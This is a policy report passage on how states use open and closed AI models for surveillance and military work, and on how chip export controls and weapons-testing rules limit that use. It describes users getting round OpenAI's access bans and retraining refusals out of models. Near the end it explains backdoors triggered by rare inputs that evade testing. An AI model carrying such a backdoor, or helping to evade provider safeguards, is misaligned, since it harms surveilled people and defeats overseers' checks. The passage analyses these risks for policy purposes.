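Online censorship is the most automated part of this system. Chinese law makes companies responsible for what their users post. To help smaller companies comply, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance sell them software that scans posts and deletes banned material within seconds. Baidu also offers a version that runs entirely on the customer's own servers.

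People still handle satire, coded language and sudden changes in what the Party considers sensitive. ASPI reviewed more than 100 advertisements for censors' jobs and found employers asking for "political acumen". The most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. Many of the jobs include correcting the software's mistakes, which helps to train it. A frontier model might replace more of the censors sooner, but at those wages a state can afford to keep employing them in the meantime.

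Researchers at North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to help build a classifier that could sort posts for social media monitoring and content moderation, according to a Reuters review carried by MyJoyOnline. Classifiers learn from many labelled examples, which take people a long time to write, so the researchers had Claude generate them. Once trained, the classifier can sort posts without Claude, so Anthropic could not stop it by closing the researchers' account.

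Reuters gives no accuracy figure and doesn't report that anyone used the classifier. Content moderation also covers fraud and pornography, so the project wasn't necessarily aimed at dissent. Still, it shows a weakness in any ban on surveillance. Claude did none of the monitoring, and a request for sample social media posts looks much like ordinary writing work, so a company would have to guess what the customer planned to do with the text.

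DeepSeek and most other commercial models perform poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian, because too few customers need these languages. To address this, China's Ministry of Education set up a state-funded laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing in 2023. The laboratory develops language models for minority languages and plans a platform to monitor opinion in them. Companies still advertise for censors who read Uyghur and Tibetan. Ordinary open models are therefore less useful for monitoring some of the people the Chinese state most wants to watch, at least until the new models are ready.

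### Has a provider's ban stopped a known programme?

The most detailed public cases come from OpenAI, which blocks access from China but regularly finds users there who have got around the block. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that promoted a tool called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to its sales material, the tool scanned sites such as X, Facebook and Telegram. One of its purposes was to find calls to join protests about human rights in China and report them to the Chinese authorities.

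One user asked ChatGPT to debug code that appeared to belong to this tool. The model named most often in the code was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which the tool would run locally. This open model has 8 billion parameters, fewer than the version of Llama behind ChatBIT. OpenAI banned the accounts, which ended the developers' coding help, but they could still use Llama for the monitoring. OpenAI couldn't see whether anyone had deployed the tool.

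OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes two later users who followed a similar pattern. One wanted promotional material for a social media "probe" that would search for extremist, ethnic, religious and political content. The other wanted a proposal for software that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people it classed as Uyghur-related. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. OpenAI described these cases as a limited snapshot of individual users.

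ChatGPT has sometimes withheld part of the help requested. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions a request to design a system that would collect posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send risk alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data, but none on collecting it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI then found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several websites.

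The refusal apparently did not stop the campaign, though hardly anyone saw the posts. The user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which probably hurt the campaign more than the refusal did. The user also claimed that 300 people in one province worked on such operations, and that local teams had tried DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, a downloadable image-recognition model. OpenAI couldn't confirm which models the teams had used.

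None of these reports describes a surveillance programme that ended because OpenAI refused to help or closed an account. But OpenAI sees only people who use its products, so its reports never include programmes that run entirely on local models. They also leave out offices that quietly give up after a refusal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different models at different stages of their work, so losing one model need not end an operation.

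Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could not only refuse users' requests but also read them, connect them with accounts on other websites and publish the results. The public knows about the Qianyue tool and the campaign against Takaichi because their operators used a closed American model for paperwork and coding.

### Exports and countries other than China

Ryan and colleagues call China the world's largest exporter of AI-powered surveillance technology. CIVICUS's interview with Ryan, *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), warns that the spread of Chinese tools threatens civic life in other countries.

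The evidence that these exports include language models is much thinner, and most of it concerns plans. The Minzu University laboratory wants to monitor opinion in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme, as well as in minority regions at home. A 2022 paper from the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence said that language barriers were hindering counterterrorism, intelligence and opinion analysis in neighbouring countries. At the Beijing Institute of Technology, a researcher who once built opinion-monitoring tools for Xinjiang now works on similar systems for Belt and Road countries. None of this shows that any foreign police force is using a Chinese language model. If such exports spread, many buyers will probably get the model inside a finished product, beyond the reach of an American company's ban.

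The ASPI and OpenAI evidence is nearly all about China, so it doesn't show whether police in Russia, Iran or the Gulf states use open models. The Russian users in OpenAI's reports were mostly writing propaganda, much of it for African readers. ASPI mentions a trial of AI in the United Arab Emirates, but it was for legal research in simple court cases, not surveillance. Police in all these countries could download the same models as police in Hangzhou, and some have similar reasons to want them, but that doesn't show they have.

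### Surveillance still needs officers to make arrests

Surveillance software can take over work from the informers who report on their neighbours and the analysts who read the files, but people still have to carry out arrests and intimidation in person. The user in OpenAI's Takaichi case also described officers arresting and interrogating a young woman suspected of a pro-Taiwan post, and plain-clothes officers putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives.

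A ruler who automates surveillance, unlike one who automates weapons, still depends on people who can refuse, but he asks less of them. An officer who would never fire on a crowd may be willing to detain one named person at home, and if the software finds the organisers early enough, the crowd may never gather. A Shanghai newspaper described an earlier police system in the city's Pudong district as moving police work from emergency response to risk management. Automated surveillance also needs fewer informers and analysts, so fewer people know whom the state is watching and could warn the targets.

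Software can also make it harder for officials to show leniency. Shanghai's prosecutors use a system trained on more than 200,000 legal documents, and they added DeepSeek to their tools in March 2025. If the system recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and send an approval form to a senior official. This requirement is the reverse of an authorization safeguard, which would make officials seek approval before they use force.

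## Chips for running models as the remaining limit

A police bureau or army that downloads an open-weight model still needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to produce answers while they are useful. Once the model is downloaded, no company can cut off access by closing an account, so hardware is the main thing another government can still withhold. The US government has taken roughly this position. Its November 2026 rule tightening controls on advanced chips also formally dropped a never-enforced control on exporting certain AI model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

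### Running a model takes far less computing than training it

To train a model, chips predict the next token of a text, work backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjust the weights. Thousands of chips may have to do this in sync for weeks. Inference requires only the prediction step.

Each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a prediction costs about two operations per weight. Working backwards costs about four more. Suppose a developer trains a model with 27 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens:

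- **Training:** 6 × 27 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations
- **Writing one token:** 2 × 27 billion = 5.4 × 10¹⁰ operations

The training takes as much computing as writing 60 trillion tokens. If 1,000 staff officers each had the model write 100,000 tokens a day, they would take more than 1,600 years to use that much. A million AI agents, each writing 25 tokens a second around the clock, would take four weeks.

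Retraining a downloaded model also takes little computing power. If each of ChatBIT's 100,000 training records had 500 tokens, one training pass over them with the 13-billion-weight model would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in a little over an hour, and one a tenth as fast would finish overnight. Chip controls therefore do little to stop an army from training out a model's refusals.

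### Memory, bandwidth and three places to run a model

Engineers often compress a model for use by storing each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte:

**Memory = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8**

At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.4 terabytes (TB) of memory, and a model with 27 billion weights needs about 13.5 gigabytes (GB). Compression can reduce accuracy, as it did for the small models tested on a laptop.

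Memory also limits speed. To write one token, a chip has to read every weight that the token uses. The rate at which it can read its memory (the bandwidth) therefore sets a ceiling for any single answer:

**Tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ data read per token**

The table applies both formulas. Tom's Hardware gives the figures for the two data-centre chips, Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT. The vehicle and drone rows use round, illustrative numbers for small commercial computers.

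| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | 27-billion model | 2.8-trillion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2–22 TB/s | 1,400–1,600 tokens/s | At least 5 chips |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | About 300 tokens/s | At least 10 chips |
| Vehicle computer | 64 GB | 200 GB/s | About 15 tokens/s | Does not fit |
| Small drone computer | 8 GB | 50 GB/s | Does not fit | Does not fit |

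In a data centre, ten Ascends could read all 1.4 TB of Kimi K3's weights about 29 times a second, so the model could write at most about 29 tokens a second if it used every weight for each token. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token. If that share were 5%, the ceiling would be 20 times higher, but the chips would still have to hold the whole model. A data centre can also write tokens for many users in one pass through the weights, so a busy system's total output is far higher than the speed of one answer.

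At 15 tokens a second, a vehicle's computer would take about four and a half minutes to write a 3,000-word brief, and longer if the model reasoned first. That is fast enough to plan the next day's route but too slow to react to an incoming missile. The model would also be weak, since Qwen 3.8 27B scores less than half as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the current Artificial Analysis index. To use the better model, a crew would have to reach a data centre by radio, and an enemy can jam the link.

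The small drone could hold a language model with 8 billion weights and run it at about 12 tokens a second, but it doesn't need one to recognise a target. Suppose an image model has 10 million weights of one byte each and checks 30 frames a second. Reading the weights would use 0.3 GB/s, less than 1% of the drone's memory bandwidth. This is why drones like those used in Ukraine can run a vision model on a Raspberry Pi.

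### What the Chinese army has tried to buy

The PLA's own procurement requests are the best evidence that chips are a chokepoint for military AI. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, one laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules forbid it to buy without a licence. It wanted to model how objects appear to radar-type and infrared sensors, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights and a Qwen model with 32 billion. A July 2025 request was for a server with Nvidia H20 chips. A year earlier, a PLA unit had tried to rent 10 million core hours on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips.

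McFaul and Bresnick add that the PLA benefits indirectly from American-designed chips. Private companies train China's best models, many of them on these chips, and the PLA then adopts the models. Denying those companies chips would therefore also slow the PLA. CSET's *Summary of “China's Military AI Wish List”* likewise concludes that relaxing export controls would help the PLA use AI for command and targeting.

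Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many of the requests specify Chinese technology, which supports him, but other units kept asking for Nvidia chips. McFaul and Bresnick can't tell how many American chips the PLA uses.

The requests are also small. Compressed to 4 bits, the laboratory's two models would need 35 GB and 16 GB of memory, so one Ascend 950DT could hold both. The laboratory probably wanted 16 chips to retrain the models or run many copies at once. A shortage might have slowed its research, but 16 chips are far too few for a national export policy to catch reliably.

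The indirect argument is stronger because training needs thousands of chips, but it applies only to future models. An army can already download today's open models, whatever happens to the companies that made them.

### The November 2026 rule

American export controls long had a gap that Chinese companies used openly. The companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but appeared to be free to rent time on them abroad, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, well out of proportion to their economies.

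On 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, moved to close the gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), this covers companies in 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The requirement applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

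The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will divert them. Chips for American-owned companies there are exempt if the seller reports them. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to the covered companies need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA reports that BIS will consider applications case by case.

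People familiar with Chinese developers' plans soon told Reuters that the rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of press reports, adds that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. Moonshot is now looking for computing in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

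All of these setbacks were in training new models, at companies that had little time to find alternatives. Nobody has reported that an army or police force had to stop running a model because of the rule.

Its threshold helps explain this. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, nearly as much as an Ascend 950DT. At 20 chips per copy, which leaves room for users' documents, 750 H200s could run 37 copies of Kimi K3. A Chinese or Russian company could still rent that many abroad without triggering this part of the rule. *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), from the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, notes that the text doesn't make clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's covered customers together.

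The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier told cloud companies that its rules did not cover providing computing as a service, and had backed a bill to give it the power to regulate such services. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already prohibited the practice.

### Chinese chips, stockpiles and smuggling

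Beijing wants its companies to use Chinese chips, but these are slower and scarcer than Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin and about a fifth of its bandwidth. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing for training. He called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei systems can sustain long training runs.

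Running a finished model is easier than training one because the work splits into many separate requests, and a failed chip interrupts one group of users instead of a months-long training run. According to McFaul and Bresnick, DeepSeek and Alibaba have committed to using more domestic chips for inference. A government can also give its army priority for these chips. But developers can't train models on the chips the army takes, so heavy military use could slow the next generation of Chinese models.

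China can also use American chips that it obtained legally. In January 2026, the United States began to consider licences for the H200, which is two generations behind the Rubin. It capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of that product's sales to American customers, and required testing in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

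By November, Beijing's own restrictions had left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia then stopped the shipments without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At 20 chips per copy, 10,000 H200s could run 500 copies of Kimi K3, and the chips in Hong Kong could run 30,000 if Beijing let them in. China's supply of American chips for inference has therefore recently depended on its own industrial policy as well as on Washington's.

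Smuggling is another way to obtain restricted chips. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), relaying CNN, reports that American authorities began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, in 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into companies suspected of diverting chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). The Reuters account in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) mentions reports that the Commerce Department had knowingly ignored smuggling.

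These accounts describe suspicions, and none gives the number of chips involved. But a government that only wants to run a model doesn't need many. Twenty H200s fit in three ordinary servers, which would be much easier to hide in a shipment than the thousands of chips a training run needs. Some lawmakers and researchers have proposed building checks into the chips, such as a way to confirm a chip's location, to make smuggled ones easier to detect.

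Governments outside the 22 countries can rent chips. The index price for an Nvidia B300 was $7.19 an hour in late November, down 7% since the end of October, according to The Business Times. A server with eight B300s has enough memory to run Kimi K3 and would cost about $500,000 a year at that price. New restrictions on Chinese customers may help other customers, since Asian data centres now have spare computing power, according to Tom's Hardware.

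### Where the shortage would be felt

Export controls have almost no effect on small onboard models. AnJie Broad explains that the American rules cover chips above certain performance thresholds, and lists data-centre products such as the A100, H100, H200 and B300. Cheap computers like the Raspberry Pi are far below those thresholds, so drone makers can buy them as ordinary electronics. A ban on selling them would affect schools and hobbyists as well as armies.

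Chip restrictions also can't easily stop a military headquarters from running a planning assistant. A model with 750 billion weights, the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, would need about 375 GB of memory, which three Ascend chips could hold. A few dozen data-centre chips could probably serve an entire general staff.

The number of chips needed for surveillance depends heavily on whether the police analyse text or video. If a 27-billion-weight model read a billion posts a day, each 100 tokens long, it would process about 1.2 million tokens a second, which requires about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. That would take 63 Ascend 950DTs at full speed, or about 300 at a fifth of full speed. China could easily supply that many, and a poorer state could rent them.

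If the same model examined one frame a second from each of 100 million cameras, at 250 tokens per frame, it would need about 1.35 million Ascends running at full speed. Police could not spare that many chips for watching cameras, so they would use small models to pick out faces or vehicles and send only selected clips to the large one. A chip shortage would make police choose which streets to watch closely, which may limit a ruler who wants to watch everyone at once.

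The other demanding use is running large numbers of AI agents. Each agent needs memory for the record of its work so far, which the chip rereads for every token. If this record takes 1 GB per agent, an Ascend chip holding the 27-billion-parameter model has room for about 130 agents. The chip can read its whole memory about 28 times a second, so each agent could write at most 28 tokens a second. A million agents would need about 7,700 chips, or about 13,500 if they used Kimi K3 on groups of 20 chips. Real systems fall short of these limits, so the number of chips needed could be several times higher.

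China could find that many chips, though doing so would set its developers back somewhat. An embargoed state such as Iran would struggle, since renting more than about 750 H200s' worth of computing abroad would bring its supplier under the November rule. For a government that is free to rent, a million agents on the smaller model would cost at least $230 million a year at the B300 price. That is a lot for a mid-sized country, but many defence budgets could easily cover it.

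The number of agents an army can run matters most when they are working against another army's agents, for instance in hacking or in planning faster than the enemy. A ruler who uses agents to write reports on dissidents can manage with fewer chips, because the work can wait overnight.

How a government gets its chips also determines how quickly others can cut off its access to them. The operator of a foreign data centre can close an account in a day, so a police force that rents chips abroad can be cut off almost as easily as one that uses a closed model. A government that owns its chips can keep running its models after any export ban, until the chips wear out or it needs a better model than they can run.

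## The cost of testing and fielding an open model in weapons

A government with a model's weights and the chips to run them can get answers from the model, but that alone does not give it a weapon. For example, an army that wants a model to spot armoured vehicles in drone video and report them to an artillery unit has six engineering jobs to do, several of which are the same whether the model is open or closed.

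| Job | What it involves | Does an open model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting representative data | Video of the enemy's vehicles in the places, seasons and light where the drones will fly | No |
| Connecting the model | Links to cameras, radios, maps and the artillery unit's software | Only if a closed model's developer would have sent engineers to help |
| Testing in changed conditions | Bad weather, unfamiliar terrain, jamming and decoys | The army can test freely, but the enemy can study the same model |
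| Reviewing security | Checks for tampering and leaks before the software joins a military network | Yes, because the army has to vouch for a file that outsiders published |
| Training operators | Learning what the model gets wrong and when to overrule it | No |
| Retesting after changes | New tests when the software, the enemy or the setting changes | The army decides when the model itself changes |

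Only the differences in the last column add to the delay that a company's refusal causes.

Modern AI makes weapons harder to test than older ones were, because models are less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning can make this worse. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon on a test range in temperate Europe, they may fit it so closely to that range that it performs poorly in the tropics, even if its original training included tropical images. They may not notice this in time, because they can't easily see what the model bases its decisions on.

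A rough calculation shows how quickly the trials add up. If a weapon misidentifies a share p of its targets, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, an army needs enough flawless trials to bring that chance under 5%:

**(1 − 0.01)ⁿ < 0.05, which gives n = 299**

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1%, an army needs 299 trials without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. It also needs a separate set of trials for every setting that differs enough to matter, so meeting the 1% standard in five settings takes 1,495 trials without an error. Simulation can supply many of these trials cheaply if it resembles real combat closely enough. The army may have to repeat the tests after a substantial update to the model.

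### What the American rules require

The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. According to CSIS, the president gave the Pentagon 90 days in June 2026 to update the directive, so some details may have changed.

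Three senior officials normally have to approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. At the second review, they have to verify that:

- the weapon works in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat it;
- engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
- operators have proper training and controls that they can readily understand;
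- the software has protection against tampering and hacking;
- someone will watch for changes in the surroundings, data or use that could cause failures;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator.

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. Engineers have to check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features and test any new operating state, such as a mode in which a drone tracks several vehicles at once. If a change affects how the weapon moves between states, for example from tracking to firing, the whole system may need operational testing again. The senior officials must also repeat their review if the weapon's algorithms, missions, settings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers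 them. Replacing a closed model with an open one, or retraining an open model to remove its refusals, could well trigger a new review.

Many systems don't need the senior reviews. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, though statutory language reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to give notice of waivers. The boundaries are also unclear, since Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive doesn't cover software that isn't a weapon system, so a planning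 assistant that only writes briefs probably falls outside it.

The directive also gives testers few specific standards to test against. It sets no number of trials and no maximum error rate, and leaves one of the under secretaries to set minimum reliability thresholds. According to NOTUS, it contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

In practice, oversight is often looser than the text suggests. In October 2026 Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers.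 The office that teaches the department's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts. In June, the GAO had found that the Pentagon's independent testing office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track weapons programmes, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

The GAO has also reported that programmes blame some of their delays on problems found in testing, which gives officials an incentive to cut corners. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered faster approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that he wants lawyers to finish their reviews within 10 days, and officials to approve network connections for tested systems within days or weeks. The armed services must also use one another's earlier test results.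 Fielding time therefore depends partly on how much risk officials will accept, so a government can shorten it without better engineers.

Weak testing may do more harm as people give up direct control of weapons. In its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees systems in which AI initiates an action while a person monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. An officer who has to start each action can catch some errors that testers missed, but one who monitors a fast system has less time to do so.

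### How long it took to replace Claude

The best evidence on how long a switch takes comes from the Pentagon, which decided in February 2026 to drop Anthropic's Claude after a dispute over the company's restrictions. Hegseth set a six-month deadline on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish account of BBC reporting. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials in September expected to have moved all classified work off Claude by October. In early October, a spokesperson confirmed in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The switch took a little over seven months and missed the deadline by about five weeks.

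Installing another model accounts for almost none of that time. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, says swapping models is simple. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Anthropic's formal exclusion. But staff had to remove Claude from each tool separately, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office on those networks takes months.

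Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and targeting data. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*), so a change to it affects many people at once. According to TVN24, analysts used Maven to go through satellite images and drone video. Claude and other language models then helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for senior officers. Kahn told the BBC that the long removal showed such tools are not plug-and-play, according to Prensa Libre's version, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*.

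The users had to adapt too. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to double-check. Kahn worries that during the switch they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones.

Seven months is a poor estimate of the engineering time alone. American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran until about a week before the announcement, according to people who spoke to the BBC, so they had good reason not to hurry. Nobody has explained why the Pentagon missed its deadline. Rival models were also less established on classified networks. The Pentagon's general AI platform drew more than 1.3 million users in five months, but Anthropic was the only one of its original suppliers that also had models in classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026).

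The Pentagon also replaced one closed model mainly with other closed ones. No public account gives the time needed to install one of Nvidia's open models on the classified networks. A government that has never used a closed model would have no old connections to remove and no habits to change.

### What the tests of the replacements found

The Pentagon began testing alternatives to Anthropic's models at the start of March. *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star, describes how 25 "power users", people in five regional commands who already used military AI heavily, tried models including OpenAI's and Google's on a platform separate from Maven. A senior defence official told Bloomberg that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that adapting the prompts to each model improved the results. Users were also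 less resistant to trying other models than the Pentagon had expected.

The official gave no scores or rankings, so we can't tell from the report whether the replacements were better or worse than Claude. The Pentagon wanted to know which models its users preferred and which were most effective at supporting operations, but the official didn't say how it judged either. The sample is also small. If 15 of the 25 had preferred one model, the true share among similar users could have been from about 41% to 77%.

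The finding about prompts affects the cost of switching models. A staff that has written hundreds of standard instructions for one model may have to rewrite and retest them for the next, whether or not the new model is open.

### Who does this work in China

China's testing rules are much harder to study from outside, but its military contracts show who does the work. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts cover drones, language and vision models, data processing and test equipment, among other things.

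Of the 338 organisations studied, all of which had won at least two contracts, over 70% were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won the most contracts, 764, but state-owned companies' contracts were worth the most in total, at $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the other companies and $43.4 million for universities and research institutes. A state-owned company's average contract was worth about $747,000, more than four times the average for either of the other groups.

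The state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, and one of its institutes supplied software for processing and fusing data. The leading company without reported state ownership was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek. It won 20 contracts, including one for a decision-support system. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which works closely with the military, won 33.

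Some of the PLA's contracts paid for checking that AI works. Northwestern Polytechnical received almost $700,000 to design and verify an unspecified algorithm. Rainbow UAV, a state-owned drone maker, won a contract to develop measures of how well a drone's sensors perform. The contract notices don't specify what standard a system had to meet or who had to approve it before fielding.

The figures are incomplete because McFaul and colleagues had no classified documents and were missing a set of notices from early 2023. The contracts with a published value total $535.5 million, a tiny share of Chinese military spending. Some companies that report no state ownership almost certainly have hidden ties to the state. The data also can't show how many of these suppliers built on open models.

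Even so, the data suggest that China has many organisations able to connect a downloaded model to military systems. Most of the newer companies and universities are not under American sanctions, so the United States would struggle to cut them all off from foreign technology and partners. A smaller state without suppliers like CETC would have to hire foreign contractors, who might refuse, as an AI company did.

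### Do open weights make testing easier?

An open model stays the same until its user changes it. A developer can update or withdraw a hosted model, and an army's test results may then no longer apply. The US government's June memorandum tells agencies to prevent unapproved changes and shutdowns, according to the White House. An army that holds the weights doesn't need the developer to promise to avoid either. It can also test the model on its own computers with secret data, repeat the same test thousands of times and study the model's internal calculations after a failure.

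Closed models can offer some of these advantages. Claude ran inside classified networks, and a contract can require a developer to leave a version unchanged. But the customer has to rely on the developer to honor the contract.

A model that stays the same still needs retesting, because the enemy and the setting change. If the model's weights are open, the enemy can also download it and try thousands of decoys against it in private. If the army has retrained its copy on secret data, the enemy's tests will predict its behavior less accurately but will probably still be useful.

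Open weights may also contain a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into the model to appear only in response to a particular trigger. The trigger might be an odd phrase in a report or a pattern painted on a vehicle. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. If the trigger occurs in one of every million ordinary inputs, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. Engineers can't simply read a trigger off the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The training data would be a better place to look, as with the hidden loyalties that worry Forethought. The American directive calls for data sources that military staff can audit, but published weights alone don't provide them.

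ChatBIT and the other military projects in public records are not known to have run into a backdoor, and a closed model could contain one too. The PLA has to trust an American company when it builds on Llama, as an American unit would have to trust a Chinese one if it used DeepSeek. Both would also have to make sure that nobody had altered their copy before it reached them.

Lack of support is a more everyday problem. When a downloaded model starts making mistakes, the army needs its own engineers or a contractor to find the fault, retrain the model and run the tests again.

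Open weights probably make testing easier for an army with good engineers and its own test ranges, and harder for one that has neither. How much time they save or add is unknown, because no government has published how long it took to field an open model and a closed one for the same job.

### Can a ruthless regime skip the tests?

A regime that doesn't care about civilian deaths could drop some of the American requirements, but many of them protect the army that uses the weapon.

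| Requirement | Would a regime indifferent to civilians drop it? |
|---|---|
| Legal review | Probably |
| Accounting for risks to people who are not targets | For civilians, but not for its own troops |
| Working despite jamming and decoys | No |
| Ending an attack that goes beyond the intended time or area | Not near its own forces |
| Resisting interference by unauthorised people | No |
| Training operators | No |

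Dropping the legal review might save little time. Hegseth's target for reviewing counter-drone weapons is 10 days, though reviewing an autonomous weapon that attacks people could take much longer.

If 30% of an army's cheap drones miss their targets, it can make up for the misses by launching about 43% more. But if one drone in a thousand attacks friendly troops, launching 10,000 would lead to about ten such attacks, and soldiers who had seen one might refuse to fight alongside the drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list friendly fire among the failures they expect from poorly tested AI weapons.

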